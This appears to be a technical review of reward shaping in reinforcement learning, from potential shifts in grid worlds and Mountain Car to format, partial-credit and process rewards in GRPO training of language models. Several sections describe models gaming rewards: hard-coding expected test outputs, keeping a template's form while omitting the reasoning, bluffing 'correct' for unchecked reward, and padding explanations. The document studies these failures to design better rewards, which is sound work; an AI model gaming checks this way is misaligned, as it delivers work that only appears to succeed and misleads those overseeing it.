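Adding a constant to every non-final potential leaves the best policy unchanged but can determine whether a learner succeeds. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, worked out why for Q-learning. If all estimates start at Q₀, the first update raises the estimate for an action only if its reward exceeds (1 − γ)Q₀. Suppose every step gives a reward of −1, shaping adds 0.1 for a good step, and the estimates start at zero.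 The good step's total reward is −0.9, so its estimate falls below those of the untried actions, and the learner tries another action instead.

With γ = 0.95, lowering all potentials by 20 adds (1 − 0.95) × 20 = 1 point to each step, which cancels the −1 step reward. Good steps then raise their value estimates immediately. In a grid world where the potential pointed straight at the goal, only the shift that matched the step reward and the starting value estimates led to the best policy within 250,000 training steps.

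The drawback is that the last step of an episode now earns an extra 20 points, because the final potential has to stay at zero. Müller and Kudenko also set the potential to zero when the time limit cut an episode off, as Grześ's rule requires. Some of their runs then kept returning to the cell where time had once run out, because the learner had received the 20 points there. Khabibullaev and Dandekar left the potential unchanged at the time limit, which avoids this problem but leaves a small remainder in the return. With 324 steps and γ = 0.99, the remainder is at most 4 percent of the largest potential, though it would be up to 61 percent with a limit of 50 steps.

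Müller and Kudenko tested DQN, a version of Q-learning with a neural network, in Cart Pole, where the learner balances a pole on a cart and earns 1 point per step. Shifting the potentials to increase the reward for each step ruined performance. To add 1 point per step at γ = 0.99, a designer has to lower the potentials by 100, and the learner then receives about 100 points for dropping the pole. Keeping the pole up forever would earn the same 100 points in small amounts, plus the task reward, but the learner dropped the pole to get the points immediately.

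Potentials that vary smoothly can also give negative shaping rewards for small improvements. If γ = 0.99 and the potential is 0.5, an improvement of less than about 0.005 earns a negative reward, because discounting subtracts more than the improvement adds. With negative potentials, small steps backwards earn a positive reward. Müller and Kudenko reduce the problem by using potentials that grow exponentially, which makes each improvement larger relative to the current potential.

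Learners such as DQN also keep a *replay buffer*, a store of past steps that they learn from repeatedly. If the potential changes during training, the shaping rewards already in the buffer may need updating. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, points out that updating only the potential of the state the learner entered breaks the cancellation, because gains and losses then come from different versions of the potential. Also updating the potential of the state it left restores the cancellation. But each update then gives the learner a new shaping problem, and Devlin and Kudenko's proof for changing potentials doesn't cover that procedure.

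Many programs also *normalise* rewards, dividing them by a running estimate of how much returns vary. Dividing all rewards by a fixed number would be harmless, but the estimate changes during training, so the learner may gain a potential at one scale and give it up at another, and the cancellation is only approximate. The estimate also includes the added term, so if a bonus makes returns vary four times as much, the same task reward shrinks to a quarter of its former size.

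### Mountain Car, levers and slot machines

In Mountain Car, learning depends heavily on the choice of potential. The car sits in a valley and has to rock to gather enough speed to reach a flag on the right-hand hill. The agent loses 1 point per step, and an episode lasts at most 200 steps. Müller and Kudenko used the car's speed as the potential. With this shaping, their DQN learner solved the task reliably in ten runs per setting, both with no shift and with the shift that cancelled the step penalty. It did not solve the task reliably without shaping.

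Lidayan and colleagues tried distance from the bottom of the valley instead, in ten runs per condition with PPO. When they added this distance directly to the reward, the car climbed further early in training but later learned to avoid the flag, since reaching it would have ended the bonus. When they used the distance as an ordinary potential, the car no longer had a reason to avoid the flag, but it learned no faster than without the potential. They suggest this was because the potential penalized rolling back, which the car has to do to build up speed.

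Their history-based potential was the greatest distance the car had reached so far in training, smoothed over time. Rolling back doesn't lower this record, so the car incurs no such penalty. The record can only rise, and the width of the valley limits it, so it meets the conditions of their theorem for ordinary training. With this term, the car explored further and learned to reach the flag sooner.

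They also built the machine with 100 levers and ran it with 32 random seeds per condition. One lever gave 10 points per pull and the others gave none. A DQN learner whose potential was the number of different levers it had tried explored more levers than an unaided one and still settled on the 10-point lever. A second learner received a bonus of ten times the entropy of its last ten pulls, a measure of how varied they were. It kept switching between the 10-point lever and others because variety earned more in total. Cycling through ten levers, including the 10-point one, earns an average of 1 task point and a bonus of about 23 per pull (using natural logarithms), while always pulling the 10-point lever earns 10 points and no bonus.

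In the slot machine experiment, an outer program trained a learner that had ten pulls on two arms, one paying 90 percent of the time and the other 10 percent. Untrained learners switched arms too often, so the added term counted pulls of whichever arm had paid first, to encourage learners to settle on one. Using the count as a potential helped the outer program find good learners sooner, and they went on to reach the best strategy. When the count was a plain bonus instead, it produced learners that stuck with the first arm to pay, even when later pulls showed it was the bad one. The bad arm pays on the first pull in about one game in twenty if the learner picks its first arm at random. Each condition had ten runs.

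In all three tasks, the designers knew enough to choose a sensible measure of progress, so the experiments don't show how history-based potentials perform when the measure has to come from a trained network in a large environment.

### Converted bonuses in Montezuma's Revenge

In 2025, Forbes and colleagues ran a harder test on Montezuma's Revenge. They trained PPO learners with the bonus from random network distillation, which rewards unfamiliar images, either in its raw form or converted by one of the methods designed to keep a bonus from changing which policies are optimal.

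| Method | Runs | Game score compared with the raw bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Raw bonus | 20 | – |
| PBIM, which takes back all bonuses at the end | 1 for each of two versions | Never scored |
| GRM, which takes each bonus back one step later | 10 for each of two versions | Lower (p = 0.009 with normalised bonuses, 0.031 without) |
| PIES, which fades the bonus out | 20 | Good early on, lower by the end (p = 0.059) |
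| ADOPS, which corrects only harmful bonuses | 20 | Higher on average |
| ADOPES, which phases in the same correction | 20 | Higher (p = 0.038) |
| ADOPES with half the bonus | 20 | Higher on average, with faster learning |

PBIM failed because its final deduction grows exponentially with episode length. In the environments where PBIM had worked before, episodes lasted at most 640 steps, which multiplies an early bonus by about 600 at γ = 0.99. Montezuma's Revenge allows 4,500 steps, and Forbes and colleagues saw final rewards of around −10¹⁹. Updates based on these rewards pushed the policy almost immediately to a single action, standing still, so the learner never explored or scored.

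This doesn't explain the result for GRM, because with a delay of one step, the deduction is only 1 percent larger than the bonus. More likely, the learner loses each bonus almost as soon as it gets it, so little encouragement remains. Longer delays did even worse in single trial runs, presumably because the deductions grew.

The PIES bonus reached zero exactly halfway through training. Scores fell quickly as that point approached and never recovered, even though the learner had the second half of training to improve on the task reward alone. The proof behind PIES assumes that a learner without the bonus will find the best policy in the time left, but here the learner couldn't even keep what it had learned.

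ADOPES did better than the raw bonus, but the evidence is weak. Forbes and colleagues compared three versions of their method with the raw bonus, and a simple correction for three comparisons would require a p-value below about 0.017. They also suspect that the standard bonus weight is too high, because PIES did well while its bonus was shrinking and ADOPES learned faster with half the bonus. They did not run the raw bonus at half weight, so we can't tell how much of the gain over the standard raw bonus would have come from lowering the weight alone.

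Capping task rewards is another easy way to lose the guarantee. Earlier work on this game capped every task reward at 1 point, which removes the difference between an item worth 1,000 points and one worth 2,000 and can change the best policy. Forbes and colleagues kept the difference by dividing the score by 1,000 instead. Their learner did much worse without that division.

### Shaping written by a language model

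Designers now also ask language models to write shaping terms. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 write reward functions as short Python programs for PPO learners. The functions didn't have to be potential-based, so policy invariance wasn't guaranteed.

In one task, the learner has to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in an 8-by-8 grid. One of the generated reward functions gave 0.02 for every step forward. The learner walked in circles, collecting a high reward but succeeding in only about 5 percent of episodes. With γ = 0.99, moving forward on two steps out of three yields a total discounted reward of about 1.3, which is more than the most the learner can get for reaching the goal. Wang and colleagues call this "reward flooding". Other functions failed because of simpler errors, such as using the wrong number for an action.

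Functions that the model wrote in a single attempt raised average success on this task from 2.3 to 58.3 percent across ten runs, but results varied widely between functions. When the model could revise its function up to three times after short trial runs, success rose to 97.6 percent, close to the 100 percent reached with a hand-written function. But in a task with four rooms, the learner did best with no added term, and in another task, with a gap in a strip of lava, single-attempt functions cut success from 64.4 to 38.2 percent.

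During the revisions, a program warned the model of possible reward hacking if the average reward was above 0.5 while the success rate was below 20 percent. A learner making real progress can also trigger this warning. In a small test with three runs per condition, removing the warning raised success in a corridor task from 71 to 100 percent, which suggests that the warning had led the model to rewrite good functions.

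It is also unclear how much the revisions themselves contributed. Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison with three language models on two tasks, this time also providing the environment description and list of common mistakes for the single attempt. After correction for multiple tests, none of the six comparisons showed a reliable gain from revising. Much of the original improvement may therefore have come from telling the model in advance what tends to go wrong.

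### Why a limited learner may need a different reward

In Montezuma's Revenge, the raw bonus performed better than the two methods that cancel it and the one that withdraws it, even though it was the only one of the four that could change which policy is best. Bahrpeyma cites other work in which potential-based shaping substantially impaired learning. These results fit an older argument against treating policy invariance as the goal.

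In 2009, Singh, Lewis and Barto proposed judging a reward by how well a learner trained on it does by the designer's own standard, averaged over the environments it may meet. As Lidayan and colleagues summarise it, the best reward then depends on what those environments share and on the properties of the learner. In 2010, *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, by Sorg, Singh and Lewis, turned this into a method that keeps adjusting the learner's reward to improve the task return. A learner with unlimited memory and foresight would not need its reward adjusted, but a *bounded* learner, which plans only a few steps ahead or ignores what it might find out, makes predictable mistakes that a suitably different reward can offset.

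The caterpillar in Lidayan and colleagues' example never leaves the weed, because it values staying at 420 and moving to the bush at 280. Assigning a potential to each plant can't get it to leave, because any such potential changes both values by the same amount. A single bonus of 200 for its first meal on the bush can, because it makes moving rank above staying. The caterpillar then goes to the bush, eats, and returns if it finds nothing, which is worth 600 in task reward.

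The argument supports a bonus chosen for a particular learner, but the same bonus can harm a better learner. Suppose only one bush in a hundred has food, instead of one in ten. The limited caterpillar now values moving to the bush at about 24, so it correctly stays on the weed even with the bonus. A caterpillar that plans for what it may learn values trying the bush at about 375 in task reward. Without the bonus, it would stay on the weed and get 420. With the bonus, it goes to the bush and loses about 45 in task reward.

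Sorg and colleagues' program checks each change against the task return, so it doesn't rely on the designer's guess. However, Bahrpeyma notes that this adds a second layer of optimisation to ordinary training, and that the measurements vary with the random seed. The check also needs some task reward to measure. In a maze where the learner has never reached the goal, for example, every candidate reward scores zero.

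## Experiments with format and partial-credit rewards in language models

A language model that has never solved a type of problem, like a maze learner that has never reached the goal, has had no reward for success to learn from. Designers therefore add rewards for following a format or for partly correct work. Most experiments with these rewards use *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, in which a program checks each response by comparing the final answer with a known solution or by running generated code against tests.

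### How GRPO compares responses

GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), one of the most widely used methods for this training, does without the critic that PPO needs. The model writes a group of responses to the same prompt, and the program scores each against the others. If response i earns the reward Rᵢ, its *advantage* is

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ)/σ,

where μ is the average reward in the group and σ is the standard deviation, a measure of how far the rewards spread around that average. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

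If one response in eight is correct, its advantage is 2.65 and each of the others has −0.38. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) describes three popular methods by what they do with σ, the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Standard GRPO divides by σ, Dr. GRPO omits the division, and DAPO discards groups in which σ is zero. This choice matters a great deal for format rewards, because they can make σ positive in a group where every answer is wrong.

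### A format reward that leaves the best answer unchanged

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, correct formatting earns another 0.1, and the checking program can find an answer only if it is formatted correctly. Every answer counted as correct then earns 1.1, while a wrong answer earns at most 0.1. Always answering correctly is therefore still the best policy, even though the format reward is not potential-based. This is consistent with the 1999 theorem, which implies only that for any such term there is some environment where it changes which policy is best.

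Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Reasoning for Language Models*, worked out why such a reward can still mislead. In their notation, a correct answer earns α, a wrong but well-formatted one earns β, and anything else earns γ. Without GRPO's division, each update then combines two pulls on the model's reasoning:

- towards reasoning that leads to correct answers, with weight (α − β) × P(correct);
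- towards reasoning that leads to well-formatted answers, with weight (β − γ) × P(well formatted).

The probabilities are the model's current success rates on that problem. If the model solves a problem half the time and formats 90 percent of its answers properly, the weights on correctness and format are 0.5 and 0.09. If it solves a harder problem 1 percent of the time and formats half its answers properly, the weights are 0.01 and 0.05, so format has five times the weight of correctness. Zhou and colleagues conclude that models tend to hack the reward on problems that are hard to solve but easy to format.

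Making β negative, so that a wrong answer loses points even if it is well formatted, would not prevent this. Zhou and colleagues point out that only the differences between the rewards matter, so rewards of 0.5, −0.5 and −0.6 train the model exactly as 1.1, 0.1 and 0 do. Zhou and colleagues suggest dividing each part of the reward by the model's current rate of earning it, estimated from the latest responses, which would make the weights 1 and 0.1 on every problem. But if none of those responses is correct, there is no reward for correctness to scale up.

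A model that can't yet produce the right answer at will is also far from the best policy. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and correct formatting earns 0.1. A long attempt at a hard problem succeeds 5 percent of the time and otherwise runs out of space before reaching an answer, while a quick guess is always correctly formatted and always wrong. The attempt earns 0.055 on average and the guess earns 0.1. Any format reward below about 0.053 would rank the attempt first again, so this is ordinary misweighting, at least until the training method rescales the rewards.

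### Why lowering the format weight may not help

If four of eight wrong responses in a group are well formatted and the format reward is 0.1, the average reward is 0.05. Each response is 0.05 away from the average, so the standard deviation is also 0.05. Dividing each response's difference from the average by the standard deviation gives the well-formatted responses an advantage of +1 and the others −1. A format reward of 0.001 produces the same advantages, because the differences and the standard deviation both shrink a hundredfold.

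| Group of eight responses | Format reward | Advantages with division | Advantages without division |
|---|---|---|---|
| All wrong, four well formatted | 0.1 | +1 and −1 | +0.05 and −0.05 |
| All wrong, four well formatted | 0.001 | +1 and −1 | +0.0005 and −0.0005 |
| All wrong, one well formatted | 0.1 | +2.65 and −0.38 | +0.0875 and −0.0125 |
| All well formatted, four correct | 0.1 | +1 and −1 | +0.5 and −0.5 |

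Without the division, a lesson about correctness is ten times as strong as one about form, as the designer intended. With it, the two are equally strong. (Programs usually add a tiny constant to σ to avoid dividing by zero, so the weight does matter once it is about as tiny. Some also calculate σ slightly differently, which gives 0.94 instead of 1.)

*Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (2026) derives the same cancellation for a method that rewards responses for agreeing with the majority. When a whole group agrees, only the added term differs between responses, so its weight cancels. In mixed groups, the weight generally doesn't cancel. In a group of eight with one correct, well-formatted response, three wrong but well-formatted ones, and four wrong and badly formatted ones, the format reward of 0.1 separates the two kinds of wrong answer by only 0.28, compared with 2 in the group where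 all the answers are wrong. The added term is therefore strongest on the problems where the model has least to learn from the task reward.

Yu (2026), in *The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical*, calls these "phantom advantages" and attributes them partly to the filter that discards groups whose rewards are all equal. If the filter uses the combined reward, a group of failed attempts passes because the added term varies among them. In Yu's experiments, training collapsed with this filter at all three weights tested (0.1, 0.3 and 0.5). It collapsed in the same way in single exploratory runs on mathematics problems, with models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Yu proposes filtering on the task outcome alone.

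However, Yu's runs with a format term or a reversed length term did not collapse within 40 steps. A large advantage for good formatting may do little damage if the model soon formats every response properly, because the advantage disappears once responses stop differing in format. If the model can keep increasing a term, responses can keep differing and the advantage can persist.

The division has side effects beyond format rewards. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that removing it improved both quality and variety when the rewards were dense and noisy, but made little difference when they were sparse and exact. In *AlphaBet* (2026), GLM-4.5-Air learned to forecast events from a reward designed to encourage accurate probabilities. With the division, its forecasts became overconfident and scored worse, but it picked the right outcome about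 as often, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem.

### Gains from rewarding form alone

According to *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026), Shao and colleagues found in 2025 that the Qwen2.5-Math models improved substantially on standard tests after training with purely format-based rewards, random rewards or even rewards for wrong answers. The improvement in mathematics from format rewards alone is unexpected if those rewards contain no information about correctness.

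*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such experiments, reports that random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. The gains largely vanished on a newer test, AIME 2025, and Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse.

The review describes three competing explanations. The first is that clipping, which limits how much a single update can change the model, amplifies Qwen's existing habit of reasoning in code. The second is that Qwen had already seen the test problems. Given 60 percent of each problem's text, it could complete 54.6 percent of the problems, compared with 3.8 percent for Llama3.1-8B. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) adds that Qwen's technical report acknowledges possible contamination from MATH. The review's third explanation is that strong models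 in general gain from such training, since some studies also found gains outside the Qwen family.

None of these explanations requires the format reward to teach mathematics. A gain on an old benchmark after format training is therefore weak evidence that the reward works. A convincing test would need several model families and problems written after those models were trained.

### Correct form without the reasoning

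*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) groups formatting exploits with other surface traits that a model exaggerates because they correlate with high scores. A required format can also fail less visibly, when the model fills in every part of the template but leaves out the work it was meant to contain.

*Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards* (Tarek and Beheshti, 2025) addressed this problem in multiple-choice medical questions. The model was told to put its reasoning between one pair of markers and its answer between another. In one response, to a question about a man with itchy, watery eyes, the entire reasoning was a sentence naming ketotifen eye drops as the most appropriate treatment, followed by the matching letter. In another, the model reasoned step by step but outside the markers.

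They trained with REINFORCE, an older method that compares each reward with a learned baseline instead of a group average. A correct answer in the right form earned 1, a wrong answer in the right form 0, and a wrong answer in the wrong form −1. They subtracted two weighted penalties from this reward. The first was for giving the answer away too early. A program converted the reasoning and stock phrases such as "the correct answer is" into lists of numbers representing their meaning, and applied the penalty if the similarity to the closest phrase exceeded a threshold. The second was a fixed penalty for writing too many words before the reasoning marker.

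Tarek and Beheshti report better-formatted reasoning, less reward hacking and good accuracy compared with their baselines. But the penalties are proxies too. The first measures how closely the reasoning section resembles certain phrases, so it could penalize sound reasoning that ends by stating its conclusion. A model could also avoid this penalty by adding enough irrelevant text to make the whole section resemble the phrases less. Neither penalty checks whether the reasoning supports the answer.

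### Partial credit for the easy tests

In a hypothetical programming task with ten tests, the reward is the share of tests a program passes. An honest attempt passes all ten with probability 0.1 and otherwise passes two, so its average reward is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28. A program that special-cases the easy tests, for instance by storing their expected outputs, passes six every time and earns 0.6 without solving the task. Honest attempts would have to pass all ten tests half the time to earn as much.

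All-or-nothing scoring reverses the order, because an honest attempt then earns 0.1 on average and special-casing earns 0. But it also makes the reward signal sparse. At a 10 percent success rate, all the attempts in a group of eight honest ones fail 43 percent of the time, and the model learns nothing from that group. At a 1 percent success rate, this would happen 92 percent of the time.

A designer might compromise by giving 1 point for a full solution and a fraction c of the usual partial credit for anything less. On average, an honest attempt then earns 0.1 + 0.18c and special-casing earns 0.6c, so the honest attempt earns more when c is below about 0.24. At c = 0.1, it earns 0.118, nearly twice the 0.06 from special-casing.

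GRPO's division undoes this. In a group with four honest attempts and four special-cased programs, there is a 66 percent chance that all four honest attempts fail. The special-cased programs then get an advantage of +1 and the honest attempts −1, whatever the value of c. When one honest attempt succeeds, the special-cased programs get about −0.32 each, which is too small and too rare to offset the +1. Averaged over all groups with this split, the advantage of special-casing is about +0.53 at c = 0.1, and reducing c further never brings it below +0.5. Discarding groups without a full solution would reverse the sign, but it would also discard the groups that partial credit was supposed to make useful.

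The same problem can arise with any reward that takes many fractional values. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) describes models trained to recommend items, with a reward based on how many people had named each item. If only one list in a group of eight earns any reward, it gets the same advantage whether its item was named by one person out of 40 or by all 40. One run with Llama-3.2-3B drifted far from its starting point after about 850 steps. A Qwen3.5-2B model trained without trouble when the designers also controlled list length, so they describe the amplification as a worst case.

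All-or-nothing scoring still depends on good tests. A program that special-cases all ten tests earns the full reward. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) studies what happens when a check accepts some wrong responses. Suppose training raises the share of responses that pass from 50 to 60 percent, while the share of passing responses that are wrong rises from 10 to 30 percent. The average reward goes up, but the share of all responses that are correct falls from 45 to 42 percent.

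Moya and colleagues proved that no monitor can detect incorrectly accepted responses from the training record alone, because the prompts, responses and test results would be the same if every accepted response were correct. Their remedy supplies the necessary independent information by checking whether a sample of accepted responses is correct, and uses the results to adjust the updates. This reversed the trend in a language model whose reward had been rising while its correctness fell.

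Partial credit also makes progress harder to measure. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), a model learned to write programs in Dafny, a language whose verifier can prove that code meets its specification. Code that compiled but failed verification still earned some reward. The average reward on held-out tasks rose from 0.022 to 0.581, but this average includes partial credit for programs that only compiled, so it isn't the share of tasks the model solved.

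Checklist rewards have the same weakness. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) splits an instruction into yes-or-no requirements, and a response that meets two out of three earns a reward of 2/3. This suits tasks where an incomplete answer has some value, but the designer has to decide whether meeting two-thirds of the requirements is worth two-thirds of the reward.

Unequal weights can rule out one shortcut but leave the opposite one open. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) trains a model to disprove false conjectures by finding a case that meets all the conditions but makes the conclusion false. The dense version of its reward gives up to 0.25 for the conditions, 0.65 for a false conclusion and 0.10 for good form. A well-formed case that meets every condition but leaves the conclusion true earns 0.35, less than any well-formed case that makes the conclusion false. But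 a well-formed case that makes the conclusion false and meets none of the conditions still earns 0.75, even though it is not a counterexample.

### When a safe reward beats an uncertain one

Special-casing is attractive because its reward is certain. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, tested how such a choice develops during training. In one of their tasks, a model had to say whether a short Python function was correct. If it called the function buggy, it had to supply an input that made the function fail, and a program could confirm the failure. A confirmed counterexample earned a reward r. The answer "correct" earned a reward b without any check, as it would if the tests missed the bug.

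On a buggy function, answering "correct" is a bluff that always earns a reward of b, while an honest attempt earns r with probability p, or pr on average. The simplest prediction is therefore that honesty persists if pr/b is above 1 and disappears if it is below 1. Bottman and Oblomkov tested this with two code models, 3-billion-parameter models on a logic task, and a smaller model that could decline to answer mathematics questions. They used groups of eight responses and omitted GRPO's normalizing division.

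No run with a ratio above 1 collapsed, but some runs just below 1 also survived. The checker rewarded only valid counterexamples or proofs, so the model got better at producing them, and p rose. If p rose fast enough, honest answers became the better choice before the model had stopped trying them. To test this explanation, Bottman and Oblomkov replaced the checker with a lottery that rewarded honest answers at random, with the same average reward at the start. In nine matched pairs of runs below the threshold on the logic task, every lottery run collapsed, while five of the checker runs survived and two were undecided. Two rewards with the same expected value at the start can therefore lead to opposite results.

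Scoring "I don't know" above a wrong answer works like partial credit for admitting ignorance. A correct answer earned 1 point, "I don't know" earned 0 and a wrong answer lost λ points. The model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, solved about 70 percent of the problems at the start, so the predicted threshold above which always declining would score better than always answering was λ = 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. In both runs with λ at about 9, the model ended up declining nearly every question, including many it could have solved. In the only run with λ at about 3, slightly above the threshold, it kept answering.

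A larger reward for honest work isn't always better. When pr/b was 3, the two code models found most of the bugs but also mistook more correct functions for buggy ones. After 100 training steps, they recognised only 45 and 52 percent of the correct functions as correct, down from 80 and 74 percent before training. When pr/b was 2, this share ended about where it had started.

These results suggest training first with a generous reward for honest attempts, then reducing it once the model has improved. On the harder version of the logic task, a model prepared this way stayed at least 67 percent honest at a ratio of 0.92, calculated from its original success rate. Without that preparation, the same model's honesty fell to between 4 and 15 percent before partly recovering. The lower reward was sufficient here because the model had gained skill, whereas the fading bonus in Montezuma's Revenge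 failed when the learner could not keep what it had learned.

Bottman and Oblomkov also calculate that GRPO's division would have shifted the threshold for one model in favour of honesty, but in the ten-test example it favours the shortcut. Leaving out the division therefore does not always help, though it makes the effect of a chosen weight easier to predict.

### Comparing partial credit with an exact score

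Most of these studies have no exact measure of the task reward, so they infer hacking from separate tests. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, built a task where a program can calculate the exact reward for every response. In this task, a model explains why a set of access rules allowed or blocked a request. Each request has ten features, such as the tool involved and the user's level of authorisation, and the program can check all 124,416 combinations of their values to find which features determined the decision.

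The exact reward combines *precision*, the share of cited features that mattered, and *recall*, the share of relevant features that the explanation cites. If three features mattered and the model cites exactly those, both are 1. If it cites eight features, including those three, recall is still 1 but precision falls to 0.375, and the combined score drops from 1 to 0.55.

Arunkumar and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps with the exact reward and with several degraded versions of it. "Recall only" gave partial credit for relevant features, with no penalty for irrelevant ones. "Sufficiency" measured how far the cited features alone would settle the decision, a score that can't fall as more features are cited. "Outcome only" rewarded the correct decision word and ignored the explanation. Before this training, the model scored 0.731 on the exact reward.

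| Reward used in training | Score under that reward | Exact score | Change in behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.871 | 0.871 (average of two runs) | Fewer irrelevant citations |
| Sufficiency | 0.940 | 0.667 | Cited far more features than necessary |
| Recall only | 0.974 | 0.692 | Cited more features |
| Outcome only | 1.000 | 0.714 | Little change, since 137 of 150 steps gave no signal |

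Explanation scores improved the most under the two forms of partial credit, even though the explanations themselves got worse. One late response cited eight features when three had determined the decision. The response was of ordinary length, so a check for long-winded answers would have missed the padding.

Outcome-only training failed for a different reason. The task was easy enough that every response soon had the right decision word, and a group of responses with identical rewards provides no training signal. The ten-test example loses its signal in the same way, except that all the responses there fail. The drop to 0.714 is within the margin of error.

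Some imperfect rewards did little harm. Two runs whose rewards could not distinguish between closely related features still reached 0.844 and 0.806, and a language-model judge did about as well as the exact reward. Arunkumar and colleagues explain the difference by *selection error*, the chance that a reward scores the worse of two explanations higher. They can measure it before training by scoring prepared examples. Selection error was 0.208 for the sufficiency reward and 0.132 for the recall-only reward, but at most 0.048 for the rewards that merged related features.

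The damage from the sufficiency reward recurred in all ten repeat runs with different models and settings, though it was clearly beyond chance in only seven. Arunkumar and colleagues made five failed attempts to explain why the size of the damage varied. The measure helps a designer spot a dangerous reward in advance but doesn't predict how much harm the reward will do. It also requires some examples whose true quality is known, which designers usually lack when they turn to a proxy.

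### Giving the task reward priority

A designer can change how the rewards combine instead of searching for safe weights. A simple option is a gate, which gives the added reward only to responses that succeed at the task. A gate can work for a preference such as brevity, but it makes a format reward pointless, because wrong answers would get nothing for good form and correct answers already have it.

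Yuan, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization*, propose something less drastic. They calculate separate advantages for the task and the added term. If the two have the same sign, the program adds them, with a weight α on the added term. If they have opposite signs, it uses

A_task × [1 − tanh(α|A_added|/|A_task|)],

where tanh is a function that approaches 1 for large values without reaching it. The bracket is always positive, so the added term can weaken the task's advantage but never reverse it. Suppose a response has a task advantage of −0.5 and an added advantage of +1, with α = 1. Plain addition gives +0.5, so training would make a response that did badly on the task more likely. The new rule gives about −0.02.

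The final step rescales the results within the group, which can still change the sign of a single advantage. Yuan and colleagues proved that a response with a negative task advantage nevertheless always stays below one with a positive task advantage. They report that, across several domains and models, the method gave the best results on the main objective and competitive results on the secondary one.

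The proof covers only responses whose task advantage isn't zero. In a group of eight wrong answers, all the task advantages are zero, so only the added term is left, and the final rescaling restores it to full size. If four of the eight are well formatted, they get +1 and the others get −1, whatever the value of α. Yuan and colleagues deliberately keep these distinctions among failed responses because they may contain useful information. A designer who doesn't want the model to learn from format alone would have to remove these groups before training.

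## Experiments with step-level, tool-use and exploration rewards in language models

A language model can take dozens of steps to write a proof, repair software or search a long video, and a single reward at the end gives little information about which steps mattered. Designers therefore also reward parts of the process. They can score each step (a process reward), reward running code or calling a search engine (a tool-use reward), or reward varied or unfamiliar attempts (an exploration reward). A model can earn all of these without solving the task. It can write sound steps that don't lead to a solution, call a tool it doesn't need, or give an answer that is unusual because it is wrong.

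### Shaping when the state is the text so far

Let s₀ be the prompt and sᵢ the text after step i. Without discounting (γ = 1), the shaping reward for step i is Φ(sᵢ) − Φ(sᵢ₋₁), and the rewards for an answer of n steps add up to

Φ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

By Grześ's rule, the final potential Φ(sₙ) must be zero, so that the total is the same for every answer to a prompt.

Suppose Φ is a scoring model's estimate of the chance that the text so far leads to a correct answer. It is 0.2 for the prompt, 0.5 after the first step and 0.7 after the second, and the program sets it to zero when the answer is finished. The shaping rewards are 0.3, 0.2 and −0.7, which add up to −0.2. If the model takes a bad step and then corrects it, so that the estimates after each step are 0.5, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, the total is still −0.2.

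If the reward is instead the sum of the raw estimates, the direct route earns 0.5 + 0.7 = 1.2 and the detour earns 2.0, so the model gains 0.8 by making a mistake and correcting it. If a correct answer earns 1 point, three unnecessary steps scored 0.5 each earn more, at 1.5 points.

Averaging the scores stops rewarding length itself but still rewards padding with easy steps. Eight trivial steps with scores of 0.95 would raise the average of the direct route from 0.6 to 0.88. Cheng and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop Summation* for using the lowest step score instead, which extra steps can never raise. A model could still score well with one flawless step that only restates the question, unless the final answer also counts.

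Setlur and colleagues proposed in 2024 to reward progress, meaning how much a step changes the chance of success. These rewards also telescope, but the final estimate of that chance remains in the sum. This is harmless if the final estimate is exactly 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, because it then just repeats the task reward. If the estimate comes from a scoring model that gives some wrong answers high scores, the sum includes a bonus for producing those answers.

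Shaping with a final potential of zero has a different drawback. GRPO compares each response with others to the same prompt, usually using one total reward per response. Shaping adds the same term, −Φ(s₀), to every total in the group, and subtracting the group average removes it, so shaping leaves the training signal unchanged.

Shaping rewards have an effect only if the program credits them to individual steps. If it credits step i with all the shaping rewards from there to the end, the sum is −Φ(sᵢ₋₁). This depends on the text before the step, not the step itself, so it can make updates less noisy but doesn't favour any continuation. Crediting each step only with its own shaping reward does favour steps that raise Φ immediately, but it leaves out the later rewards that would cancel this preference, and the theorem doesn't cover this way of learning.

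### A length predictor and a controller

*Length Value Model* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a potential that a program can compute for any text. After each token, the model predicts how much text remains. If l tokens remain, its target is −(1 − γˡ), a number between −1 and 0. With γ = 0.999, this is −0.63 when 1,000 tokens remain and −0.10 when 100 remain. Used as a potential, the prediction would give a positive reward to a token that brings the end closer than expected. Since the potential is zero at the end of the text, the sum of these rewards would not favour short answers, unlike an ordinary length penalty.

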